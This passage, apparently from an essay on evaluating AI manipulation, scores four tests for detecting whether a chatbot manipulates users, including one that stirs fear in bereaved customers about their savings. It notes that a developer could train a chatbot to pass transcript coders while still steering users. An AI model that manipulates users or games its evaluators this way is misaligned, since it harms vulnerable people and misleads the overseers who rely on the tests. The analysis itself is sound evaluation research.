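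Groups of 200 are also only just large enough. They give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 between two groups. The history test compares the effect of disclosure across four groups, so the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.10.

The researchers would also need the company's instructions and stored data, and the company might replace the model before they finished. Version B raises a more serious problem, because no ethics committee should let researchers frighten recently bereaved people about their savings. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, even though the decisions in their study were hypothetical. A tester could instead send the chatbot messages from invented customers, some bereaved and some not, and count how often it appeals to fear. This would reveal the chatbot's method but not how well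 it works on people in mourning.

### Scoring the tests

The scores below rate each test on the five criteria of workability. A test gets 2 if it meets a criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The scores are judgments, and someone with a different chatbot in mind might change several of them by a point.

| Criterion | Endorsement | History | Relationship | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
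| Rests on evidence someone can collect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separates clear cases | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't require reading the machine's mind | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't impose the tester's values | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Is affordable and hard to game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reasons test has the easiest evidence to obtain because an evaluator can start with just a transcript. The endorsement test needs an informed view that researchers can only approximate, the history test needs company records, and the relationship test needs months of observation to measure lost self-trust.

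On clear cases, the endorsement test loses a point because it can pass a subliminal command if the listener would endorse the result. The history test loses a point because people sometimes reject an honest argument when they dislike its source. The relationship test scores 0 because it could pass the chatbot in version A, which counts against it as a test of manipulation but not as a test of dependence. The reasons test gets these cases right as long as coders accept that fear is a fitting response to lung cancer.

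All four tests avoid the problem of determining a machine's intentions, since none of the verdicts on Dana's chatbot depended on what it intended. The endorsement and history tests also leave the final value judgment to the person, although someone else selects the evidence or words the disclosure. The reasons test requires coders to decide what is relevant, and the relationship test requires a tester to decide how much independence people need.

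Transcript coding and the endorsement test have equal scores for cost and gaming, but their strengths are opposite. Coding transcripts is cheap, but a developer could train a chatbot to satisfy the coders while still steering its users. The endorsement test is expensive but harder to game, because the chatbot has to leave people closer to their own informed views. A company can improve its history score without changing its methods if users come to regard those methods as normal. It can improve its relationship score by making its assistant easy to leave, which the test is meant to encourage, but this might not restore anyone's confidence.
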